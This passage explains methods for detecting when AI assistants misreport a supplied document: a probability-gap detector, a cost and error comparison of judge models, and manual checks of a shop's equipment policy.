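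$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Bigr].$$

A small gap is suspicious because the model would have found the sentence about as likely without the document. On the RAGTruth dataset, the detector had an AUC of 71.7% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 74.5% with a 14-billion-parameter model. MiniCheck, a trained verifier, reached 83.1% when it read the whole document, and a language model acting as judge reached 85.3%.

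The small version used about 1/47 of the judge's computation. But MiniCheck was far more accurate than the small version and used less than twice as much computation, so the detector is mainly useful where no suitable trained verifier exists. The detector did worst on a benchmark of short factual answers, at 60.3%. A model can often produce such an answer from memory, so removing the document makes little difference even when the document supports the answer.

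Two checkers with the same overall score can make very different mistakes. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five decision models, which return a fixed verdict and a probability instead of writing text. On 2,675 replies based on supplied documents, GPT-6 Sol and two of the decision models all had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%. The last two columns of the table apply their error rates to 1,000 replies, of which 50 misreport the document.

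| Judge | Misreports missed | Sound replies flagged | Missed in 1,000 replies | False alarms in 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's decision model | 31.5% | 3.2% | 16 | 30 |
| jev, from TypeSafe AI | 20.6% | 14.4% | 10 | 137 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 3 | 274 |

GPT-6 Sol is a good choice if the shop has staff to read the 321 flagged replies, because it finds 47 of the 50 misreports. If the shop blocks flagged replies automatically, Perplexity's model is better, because GPT-6 Sol would block more than a quarter of the good replies. Perplexity's model is also much cheaper, at 9 cents to judge all 2,675 replies, compared with almost 11 dollars for GPT-6 Sol.

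Liu, Xue and their co-workers also sent the cases where the strongest decision model was least confident to a second decision model. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, higher than GPT-6 Sol's, at a small fraction of the cost. The judges' stated confidence is only a rough guide to which verdicts need rechecking. Across the five kinds of hallucination in the study, 69% of GPT-6 Sol's errors came with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

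### Which of the six claims slip through

Nobody has run these checks on the equipment policy, so this table gives the results that seem likely from how each one works. The first check requires an exact quotation of a whole sentence for every claim. The second is Bouke's comparison with and without the policy, and the third is a trained verifier such as ContextCheck. The policy supports only the last claim.

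| Claim | Exact quotation | With and without the policy | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened items can be returned within 30 days. | Passes | Uncertain | Probably caught |
| Opened items will be exchanged within 14 days. | Passes | Passes | Often passes |
| Refunds are paid within five days. | Probably caught | Probably caught | Probably caught |
| The policy recognises a legal right of return. | Probably caught | Uncertain | Probably caught |
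| Section 4 excludes custom orders. | Passes | Passes | Uncertain |
| An unopened custom chair cannot be returned. | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |

The refund deadline is the easiest error to catch, because the policy contains no sentence to quote for it. But the model could quote the sentence about the 30-day return period, and a program that only checks that the quote appears in the policy would accept it. The invented section number is easy to miss because the exclusion it refers to is real. A program could catch it by checking whether the document has a section 4.

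The promise to exchange opened items is the most likely to get past these checks, and it could do real harm, because it tells customers they are entitled to an exchange that is up to the manager. The model can quote the right sentence in full and still make this error. An instruction to abstain doesn't apply, since the policy covers opened equipment. Bouke's detector would probably rate the claim as well supported. If the policy raises the probability of "14" from 10% to 90%, that token adds 2.2 to the sum, while a "will" that is equally likely with and without the policy adds nothing, so the average is still high even though the error is in "will". A trained verifier has the best chance of catching the error, but the claim drops a qualifier, and the verifiers in Yin and colleagues' tests detected that type of error less than half the time.

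A narrower check might work better. A program could have a model list every condition in the quoted sentence and then look for each one in the reply. The sentence on exchanges has three conditions: the equipment is opened, the customer has 14 days, and the manager has to agree. The claim omits only the manager's agreement.

### A minute with the document

A reader can make the same comparison without any software. Suppose the assistant replies, "Yes, you can exchange your opened printer within 14 days," and links to the policy. The reader can start by searching the policy for "14 days" and reading the whole sentence, not only the words that match the reply. Here the sentence contains "may" and ends with "at the manager's discretion", so the "yes" was too strong.

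Exceptions are often in a neighbouring sentence. Here, the next sentence excludes custom orders, which matters if the shop built the printer to the customer's specifications. In a long handbook, the exception may be pages away, so it also helps to search for the name of the item and for words such as "except", "unless" and "only".

The last step is to check what the text leaves out. The policy doesn't specify who pays for postage. The 30 days for returns run from delivery, but the policy gives no starting point for the 14 days for exchanges, so a customer who opened the printer a week after it arrived needs to ask the manager which date counts.
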